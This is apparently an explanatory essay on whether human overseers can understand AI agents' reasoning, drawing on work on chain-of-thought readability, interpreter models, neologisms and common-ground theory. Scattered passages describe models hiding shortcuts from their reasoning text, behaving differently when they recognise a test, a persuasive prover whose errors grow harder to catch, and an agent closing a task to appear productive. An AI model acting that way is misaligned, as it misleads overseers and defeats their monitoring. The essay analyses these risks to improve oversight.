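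A reward for writing in English does not penalize a model for mentioning a shortcut, since the model could earn the reward by admitting the shortcut in English. The risk that a model will hide a shortcut grows when a grader judges whole passages for clarity or good conduct, because leaving out an awkward step may score better than explaining it. Kirchner and colleagues had already warned that direct pressure on reasoning text could encourage a model to hide its intentions, which was one of their reasons for suggesting a separate translator.

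Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text when told to. Cheng reports that Gemini models do this better than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on a test created after its release. Greater control makes a model's readable reasoning weaker evidence of whether the work went as described.

Developers can check whether training for readability makes a model's reasoning leave out shortcuts if they train on tasks where the solution itself shows that the model took one. They can then measure the share of shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention, before and after the readability training. If that share rises while readability scores improve, the training has made the text easier to read but less useful for oversight.

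### Training models to shorten with a partner

All of these methods try to keep a model's language close to ordinary English. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi have worked on the opposite skill, shortening a description once a partner knows it. In 2024, they found that models could often understand a partner's increasingly brief language but did not shorten their own unless instructed to.

Hua and colleagues then tried to train the skill in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*. They trained models on examples in which someone refers to the same thing again in a shorter form. The models' messages became up to 26% shorter. The human directors in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram task cut their descriptions by about 80%, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

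Examples of successful shortening may teach a model what short names look like without teaching it to wait until a partner has accepted the longer description. A stricter test would give the model a partner who sometimes fails to understand and count how often the model goes back to the full description.

This training helps an overseer who works with the agent from the start, because she has less to read and can object to a name she doesn't recognise. It may make oversight harder for a colleague who takes over on the second day. Brennan and Clark's directors tended to return to ordinary words for a new partner, and a model trained to form conventions would need to do the same. It would also have to be told that the reader had changed, since two people may use the same account.

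### Giving people words for a model's concepts

In another 2025 paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people will need new words to understand AI systems, because existing words don't always match the concepts the systems use. As a demonstration, they taught a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) develops a method for teaching a language model new words. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers add a list for a new word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They then adjust the new numbers until including the word in a request produces a chosen kind of answer, such as a short one or a wrong one. The word gets its meaning from examples of that behaviour, so nobody has to define it first.

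The new words worked well for controlling answers. In one test, the researchers wanted answers that combined up to three properties, labelled "short", "numerical" and "likely". Using the new words achieved this more successfully than giving a few examples in the prompt, especially when "likely" was one of them.

The researchers also asked the model what its new words meant. Because a one-word reply can't express much, they used questionnaires to ask, for example, what kinds of responses the word describes or how one would plan such an answer. Google's Gemini then summarised the replies. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the summary correctly identified that behaviour, even though the word's numerical representation had started as a copy of the one for the ordinary word "single".

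The model's description of a word could still be wrong, so the researchers tested it by replacing the word in a prompt with the description. If the model behaves the same way, the description has captured something real about the word's effect. The same substitution could test a proposed reading of o3's "Redwood".

Some descriptions passed the test without helping a person. The model occasionally offered a synonym that looked unrelated to a human reader but had a similar effect on the model. If the payroll agent explained "settled" as "umbrella", and "umbrella" did make it leave totals unchecked, the translation would be correct but the overseer would learn nothing from it. The test shows only that two expressions are equivalent for the model. Finding out whether they share a meaning for a person requires a test with people, such as asking them to predict what the model will do when it reads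 the word.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) ran a test of that kind with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It learned without human games and had no words for its concepts, which could therefore differ from those of human players.

Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to concepts. They kept a concept only if another chess program could learn it from examples and it was not already common in human play. For each concept they kept, they collected chess positions that illustrated it.

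Four top grandmasters first solved a set of these positions on their own, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With only four people, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles.

The study is encouraging because people learned from a system that couldn't explain itself in words, but they did so under conditions that few overseers have. Chess has fixed rules, every position is fully visible, and a player can work through the consequences of a move. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world. An overseer who encounters a new sense of "watchers" in a model's reasoning has no ready set of examples to practise on, and may know less about the task than the model does.

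The method also takes time for each concept, so it suits concepts that stay the same for years, such as those in a finished chess program. It would be much less useful for a label that an agent coins and drops within a day, or for a model whose successor, released a few months later, behaves differently.

### AI interpreters

Overseers can't learn every new term themselves, so developers increasingly give the job to another model. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise hundreds of thousands of training episodes from Mythos 5, and Kim and Lee's translator rewrites a solver's work. An interpreter model could do this for every log, and readers could ask it questions.

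The reader then depends on the interpreter's accuracy. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, and theirs did so 99.8% of the time. That rules out an interpreter that corrects or changes the answer, but it doesn't establish that the reasoning leading to the answer is the solver's. Suppose the payroll agent writes "Feb settled, send Mar" in its log, and the interpreter translates this as "February is complete, so the March file can go to the bank." If the agent no longer uses "settled" to mean "complete", the translation keeps the original conclusion but gives the overseer a false reason for it.

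A fluent interpreter may do more harm than an awkward one because its sentences look finished, whereas a terse log entry such as "Feb settled" gives the reader at least some reason to question it. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover shows how serious this problem could become if training rewarded an interpreter only for being convincing. In a pilot study with ten people, the sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues treat this result with caution because the participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have become tired or changed how they judged.

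Researchers can check an interpreter by the effect of its translations. In 2017, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed that a message between two programs and an English phrase mean the same thing if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs. By this standard, "child" is a good translation of Lee and colleagues' "punk" if it leads the second program to predict the same scene. Researchers could also test a paraphrase of a model's reasoning text by substituting it for the original. If the model then continues differently, the paraphrase has lost or added something that mattered to the continuation.

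This check can miss an inaccurate paraphrase, because a model may reach the same answer if it could have solved the problem without either version. Du and colleagues found that much reasoning text has little effect on the answer, so the check is most informative for passages that researchers already know affect the answer.

Other interpreters describe a model's internal activity rather than its text. For LatentQA (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt trained a language model to answer questions in English about another model's activity. The answers could reveal something the model's written reasoning leaves out, such as a shortcut. But such an interpreter learns from cases where researchers know the right answer, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was following. Overseers need the interpreter most when nobody knows the answer, and in those cases it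 may fall back on familiar descriptions from its training.

Adding a second interpreter to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two copies of one model would probably both interpret "settled" in its usual sense, and their agreement would give the overseer unfounded reassurance. Like Clark and Brennan's regress of acceptances, the chain of checks has to end in another kind of evidence, which here can come from outside the language. If the interpreter translates a message as "February is complete", the overseer can open the February accounts.

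## Human assumptions about shared background that fail with AI systems

An overseer who asks a payroll agent about "the February accounts" needs it to open the accounts she means. Clark and Marshall (1981) concluded in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* that people can rely on phrases like this because they infer mutual knowledge from belonging to the same community, perceiving the same things and having taken part in the same conversation. All three inferences are less reliable when one partner is a language model.

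### How people infer what they share

Clark and Marshall begin with an example in which Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night. She means *Monkey Business*. If they both read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* was on, and only Ann saw the correction in a later edition, Bob will think of the wrong film. If Bob saw the correction too, and Ann knows he did, but he doesn't know that she did, he may still think of the wrong film because he expects her to be going by the morning paper.

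Every fix of this kind exposes a further condition. Ann must know that Bob knows, and that Bob knows she knows, and so on without end, yet people choose such phrases in seconds. Clark and Marshall propose that people look for one piece of evidence that supports the whole series. If Ann and Bob read the correction together, neither has to work through the steps. In general, a state of affairs G makes p mutual knowledge if both people have reason to believe G, G indicates to each that the other has reason to believe it, and G indicates p to both.

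| Basis | Example | What Ann must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Community membership | Both are educated Americans, so she can mention George Washington | They both belong, and everyone who belongs knows this |
| Physical copresence | They are looking at a candle on the table between them | Bob is looking when she is, paying attention and rational |
| Linguistic copresence | She says she bought a candle, then mentions "the candle" | All of that about her earlier remark, and that he understood and can recall it |

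The weaker people's evidence that they share some information, the more they have to assume. Two people looking at a candle together have little to assume, but they have to assume more if one of them only mentioned a candle earlier. People make such assumptions by habit because, as Clark and Brennan point out, they couldn't begin to coordinate without taking a vast amount of information as shared. A user usually has weaker evidence about a model than about a person, and so has to assume more.

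### Reading a community's texts

Training on the writing of accountants, psychiatrists and chess players often gives a model the knowledge that everyone in those communities shares, or at least the part they write down. The model may still lack what people learn only by working together, such as that a payroll office's bank closes its help line early on Fridays, or that a three-cent error in that office nearly always comes from rounding.

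This gap is easy to miss because people who judge that someone belongs to a group also assume that person knows what its members know. In Clark and Marshall's examples, Ann may judge that Bob knows nineteenth-century history from the way he describes the German revolution of 1848. She can then assume he knows everything else such a person would know. This inference usually works among people, because someone who talks like a payroll clerk has usually been one. But a model can talk like a payroll clerk and a psychiatrist in the same reply. Its fluency shows what it has read, but is poor evidence that it knows what clerks learn on the job.

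The partners must also know that they belong to the same community. At Stanford, two people can call Memorial Church "the church" only if each knows that the other is a member of the university. The full name can work without that knowledge. An agent writing a report often doesn't know which communities its reader belongs to, so it may use a programmers' word like "footgun" in a report that a payroll manager will read.

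The missing knowledge is mostly a limitation of present designs, since an office can give the agent its procedures and a year of correspondence. It is harder to make fluent talk a reliable sign of shared practice, because the inference would fail for any system that learned the talk without the practice. New employees also arrive with textbook knowledge and learn the rest, but their colleagues expect them to have gaps. People are less likely to explain the basics to someone who already sounds like an expert.

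### Seeing the same thing

When Ann and Bob look at the candle, each also sees the other looking. A user and a model have no such shared view unless a developer builds one. For example, an overseer may see a spreadsheet with the February row in red, while the agent has received only the numbers. If she asks about "the red one", the agent has to guess which row she means. And if the agent read the file at nine and she corrected it at noon, they have different versions, like Ann and Bob with their two editions of the newspaper.

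Brennan (1998) argues in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that graphical desktops are easy to use because what is on the screen is a good estimate of what the user and the computer share. A user who clicks on a file sees the same icon that the computer will act on.

Typed commands gave users much less help. Brennan describes Don, who tries to copy two files into a directory called "public" that he has forgotten to create. The computer copies the first to a file named "public", then overwrites it with the second. Don gets no error message because both commands are legal. Asking him to confirm the overwrite would have exposed the misunderstanding. The equivalent for an agent would be a display of what it received and when, so this assumption fails only in present designs.

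Attention is harder to establish. Ann can tell from Bob's gaze that he is attending to the candle, but a document's presence in a model's input doesn't show that it affected the answer. Looking isn't always enough for people either. *Dissecting Common Ground* examines an operating room in a teaching hospital, where people learning to recognise structures during endoscopic surgery had to repair a reference. The overseer can ask the agent to quote the row it means, which comes close to pointing and is better evidence than the agent saying it has read the file.

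### Remembering the same conversation

In *Reference Diaries*, Clark and Marshall describe a mental archive of the facts people need to refer to things. Someone who says "the candle" assumes that the listener's archive has the right entry. With people, this assumption is often reasonable, because a colleague will probably remember yesterday's argument better than a passing remark from last spring.

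A model loses information in less familiar ways than a person does. The earlier conversation may be gone once a session ends, may be replaced by a summary mid-session, or may have taken place with a different agent. The user's screen may not show this. If she then says "do it the way we agreed", the model may answer fluently from a summary that omits the agreement.

This failure, too, comes from how current systems are designed. Software can keep every word of a conversation, which human memory can't. Brennan and Janet Cahn proposed in 1997 that a system should add something to its record of shared information only after the other party had accepted it. The user could reply "ok", ask "huh?", begin a correction with "no, I meant", or give up with "never mind". Misunderstood material would stay out of the record until the user and system had repaired it. A good record must also influence what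 the agent does, since agents with complete histories have acted on proposals that users never accepted.

### Who pays for a misunderstanding

The principle of least collaborative effort makes sense if both partners want to avoid wasted work. A colleague who misreads a request may have to redo the job and apologise. Abbaschian writes that an AI agent that passes on messages has no social reason to hesitate.

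Abbaschian imagines a head of state who tells an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more serious reading. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order and summarises it for the minister, who takes the summary's lack of hedging as a sign of urgency. Nothing in the chain prompts anyone to ask what the head of state meant.

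Brennan noticed a similar imbalance in much simpler systems. Because people and computers have such different abilities, the user has to do most of the work of preventing misunderstandings.

Companies do have something to lose when their systems go wrong. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, compare a robot to Susan, who serves customers in a bakery. If she cheats a customer, the customer blames her but holds the bakery legally responsible. The company behind a payroll agent may be responsible in the same way, but it takes no part in the conversation, so it can't notice that the overseer has misunderstood "settled".

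Developers could change the agent's behaviour by lowering its reward whenever a reader acts on a wrong interpretation. OpenAI took a step in this direction by training a model with a weaker verifier. The assumption that being misunderstood has consequences for the speaker could therefore hold in principle for an AI system, as long as those consequences affect what the model does. Oversight doesn't depend on whether the model could mind being misunderstood.

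### When "okay" is weak evidence

Brennan and Eric Hulteen worked out what a computer system that takes spoken commands should tell its user after each one. They distinguished eight states, which start with not attending, include recognising the words, interpreting them and choosing a command, and end with acting and reporting the result. For example, "I heard you say read email messages" shows that the system has recognised the words, while "OK, I'll read email messages" shows that it has chosen a command.

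When programmers tie each message to the state that triggers it, the message is good evidence of that state. But a language model can write "Understood, I'll leave March open" because this is a common and well-liked reply to an instruction, even if nothing in its later work depends on the instruction.

The user's acceptance is also weaker evidence of understanding than it would be between people. Brennan warns that users get into the habit of answering confirmation requests automatically. Abbaschian cites a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, which found that people are less likely to start a repair when they know their partner is artificial. A developer who treats every unchallenged message as understood will therefore overestimate how much users understand.

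Better design can make acknowledgements more informed. The software could lock the March file when the instruction arrives and acknowledge the instruction only once the file is locked. Sincerity is harder to achieve, because a sincere "okay" has to match what the speaker believes, and philosophers disagree about whether models believe anything. In practice, though, people also say "okay" without meaning it, and their partners find out by watching what they do next.

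### One name, many partners

People make conceptual pacts with particular partners, whom they recognise by face, voice or name. That partner normally remembers what they agreed yesterday. An AI product with the same name as yesterday may not, because the company can replace the model overnight and many copies may be running at once. One copy may have agreed with the overseer to call the bank transfer "the bank leg", while the others have never come across the phrase.

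Developers can announce when they replace a model or keep the old version available. Copies of a model are a harder problem, because runs that receive different inputs have different histories, and no design can give them a common one unless they exchange records. If they exchange records, they might keep to an agreement more consistently than a human team working in shifts, which is the best argument that the problem is manageable.

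Records only partly solve the problem of new versions. A new model could be given a record saying that "settled" means "checked and closed" and still apply a different standard for what counts as checking. An overseer who has tested her understanding of the word on 20 payroll totals would need to repeat the test after each change of model.

### Time to object

People talking face to face can interrupt each other at any moment. In one of Brennan's examples, a user asks a system to read her email and it replies, "I heard you say Delete email messages." The reply reveals the misunderstanding, but it helps only if she can stop the system before it deletes the messages. Brennan and Hulteen therefore recommend that a system ask for confirmation before it carries out a risky command. When the risk is low and the system has been recognizing the user's speech correctly, it can go ahead without asking.

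Many agents have a stop button, but stopping is cruder than interrupting, because an interruption can also tell the speaker what went wrong and let them continue. The model usually can't interrupt a user who is typing a long instruction based on a mistake. Developers could remove both limitations.

The difference in speed is harder to remove. Suppose an agent takes two actions a second, and the overseer needs five seconds to read a line and object to it. The agent will have taken ten more actions by then, and only slowing it down would close the gap. The best answer, which Brennan and Hulteen's advice suggests, is to make the agent wait only before actions that nobody can undo. That is enough if the agent and the overseer agree on which actions those are. An overseer reading a log of finished reasoning is too late to interrupt that reasoning.

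### Can a model take part in mutual belief?

A more basic objection is that mutual knowledge requires two parties who can know things. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and a text contains only the expressions. If they are right, a text-only model that writes "February" has not learned to connect the word with the month. Many current models also learn from images and the results of their actions, so the argument doesn't directly cover them, though it is disputable whether such training teaches them anything about communicative intentions.

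*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) challenges a related argument, even for models trained only on text. Suppose Luke has just read that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and knows nothing else about Peano. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. So Luke's beliefs can't be what connects the name to Peano. The connection comes from the history of people passing the name on, and the text a model learns from has the same history.

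For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether models' words refer depends on whether models belong to our speech community. They leave that open, along with whether the model itself refers to anything.

Their argument is weaker for words that have drifted. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because they defer to people who know the difference. Nothing suggests that o3 was deferring to anyone when it began to use "watchers" for whoever grades it. On the historical view, either the word kept its old reference and o3 was misusing it, or it gained a new one from a practice that involved no human community.

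A name that a model has just invented has no history of use. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and state true facts about them under a made-up name. It described "Marion Starlight", recognisably Robespierre, who wrote a pamphlet supporting the third estate, had a role in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from human writing as a photocopy inherits its meaning from the original.

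Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the people who rated the model's answers in training, or from its creators, its user or its readers. They have doubts about all four but find the readers the most promising. On a simple version of that idea, "penny-shear" would mean whatever its reader took it to mean, so an overseer could never misread it. A better version would have to explain what makes one reading correct.

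It is simpler to suppose that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have such states, at least for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. But for mutual belief, the model would also need beliefs about what its reader believes.

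Clark and Fischer argue instead that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a character, like a ventriloquist's dummy, and knowingly pretend to interact with that character. When a robot called Smooth said "Cheers!" to a woman in Denmark, she raised her glass and replied. She then spoke to her companions in Danish, a language the robot had not used, which would have been rude if the robot were a person. Clark and Fischer count Siri and Alexa as depictions too. On their account, the common ground a user builds with an assistant is part of a pretence, and the people behind the product are responsible for what it says.

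Several critics replied that people treat robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer (2023) answer in *On depicting social agents* that they define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans. No program can meet that definition, however well it tracks what its user knows, so better behaviour could never settle this part of the dispute.

In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, Malle and Zhao (2023) separate the philosophical claim that robots are depictions from the psychological claim that people think of them as depictions. Experiments can test only the psychological claim. An overseer can't use either claim to determine whether a report about February is accurate. Clark and Fischer accept that people can exchange real information with a depicted character, so the report isn't worthless just because it comes from one.

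Brennan avoids the dispute by reserving "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and using "shared context" for people and computers. Her design recommendations work equally well with either term.

### Is coordinated behaviour enough?

If Brennan's designs don't need mutual belief, oversight may not either. *Mind Reading at Work: Cooperation without Common Ground* (2021) offers some support for this idea. It reports that engineers doubt whether a computer needs a symbolic representation of common ground, and that they now understand much better how to make computers reason about action.

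Worden (2026) takes the opposite view in the draft paper *AI and World Models*, arguing that language models have no stable representation of common ground and that a reliable system needs an explicit one built with symbolic methods or conventional software. One of Worden's examples is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge list of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test problems right, we have learned only that those 120 entries are correct. We trust a pocket calculator with new problems because somebody understands how it works in general.

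The same worry applies to the overseer's test of "settled". If she and the agent agree on all 20 payroll totals, and the 20 were a random sample, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with disagreement on up to about 14% of all such totals. It is also weak evidence about a kind of total that wasn't in the sample, such as one that includes back pay.

But Worden goes too far in denying that a passed test shows anything beyond itself. If the test cases are a random sample, the results support a conclusion about the whole set they were drawn from. We also trust colleagues with new tasks even though no one has a workable theory of their brains, partly because we assume their minds resemble ours. That assumption is much less safe for a model.

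Someone who thinks that behaviour is enough can ask for more revealing tests, and Clark and Marshall's newspaper stories would make good ones. In one version, the agent reads a correction to the February total that the overseer hasn't seen. If it keeps track of what she knows, its report should mention the correction. In another, she has seen the correction but doesn't know that the agent has, so the agent should make clear which figure it is using. An agent that reliably passed such tests could do most of what mutual knowledge lets people do. According to Clark and Marshall, people also find it hard to follow the series "she knows that he knows that she knows" beyond about four steps.

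This is a good answer to questions about results, but it isn't enough for questions about reasons. If the overseer and the agent always pick out the same accounts, it makes little practical difference whether the agent believes anything about her. But a model that leaves February open because it recognises a test behaves just like one that would do so anyway. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two, however well the model and the overseer coordinate.

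### When the parties need to share very little

The grounding criterion depends on the purpose of the exchange, so an overseer who only wants to know whether a result is right may need to understand very little of a model's work.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The problem, which had been open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

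For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for a table with 20 rows and 20 columns. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly 20³, or 8,000, operations. The AI systems proved that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs is not bounded by any fixed power of the number of rows.

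Aaronson notes that both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. To find out whether the theorem is true, a mathematician needs to understand the formal statement and the definitions it uses, confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and trust the checker. She doesn't have to follow the argument. If the model had named one of its intermediate results "penny-shear", the check would come out the same.

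She has to read the definitions carefully, because Lean checks the statement as written, not the one she has in mind. If the definition of a calculation accidentally allowed only addition, the theorem would be true for a trivial reason. The kind of number also matters, because in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant and the theorem is false. This is a small amount of common ground, and community membership is a good basis for it, because mathematicians defined the permanent in writing long before any model used the word.

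Someone who wants to learn from the proof or use its ideas elsewhere has a higher criterion. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee's experimental rules for 2027 allow authors to use AI but require each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

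A checker can establish that a theorem is true even if no author understands why, so the video serves a different purpose. Viewers can't ask what a term means, however, and authors can rehearse an explanation they don't fully grasp. Live questions would give stronger evidence of understanding, but would take much more of the reviewers' time.

Parts of the payroll job resemble the proof. The overseer can require the March total to match the accounts department's figure to the cent, and can have an ordinary program compare the two, whatever the agent called its steps.

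She can't check the agent's intentions this way. Suppose she wants to know whether it closed February because it believed the total was right or because closing the month would look like progress. Nobody has defined honest effort precisely enough for a program to test for it. She has to rely on what the agent writes, how it behaves in tests it may recognise, and still unreliable methods for reading its internal activity. She could ignore a private term in the middle of a checked proof, but to judge whether the agent acted in good faith, she has to know what it meant by "settled".
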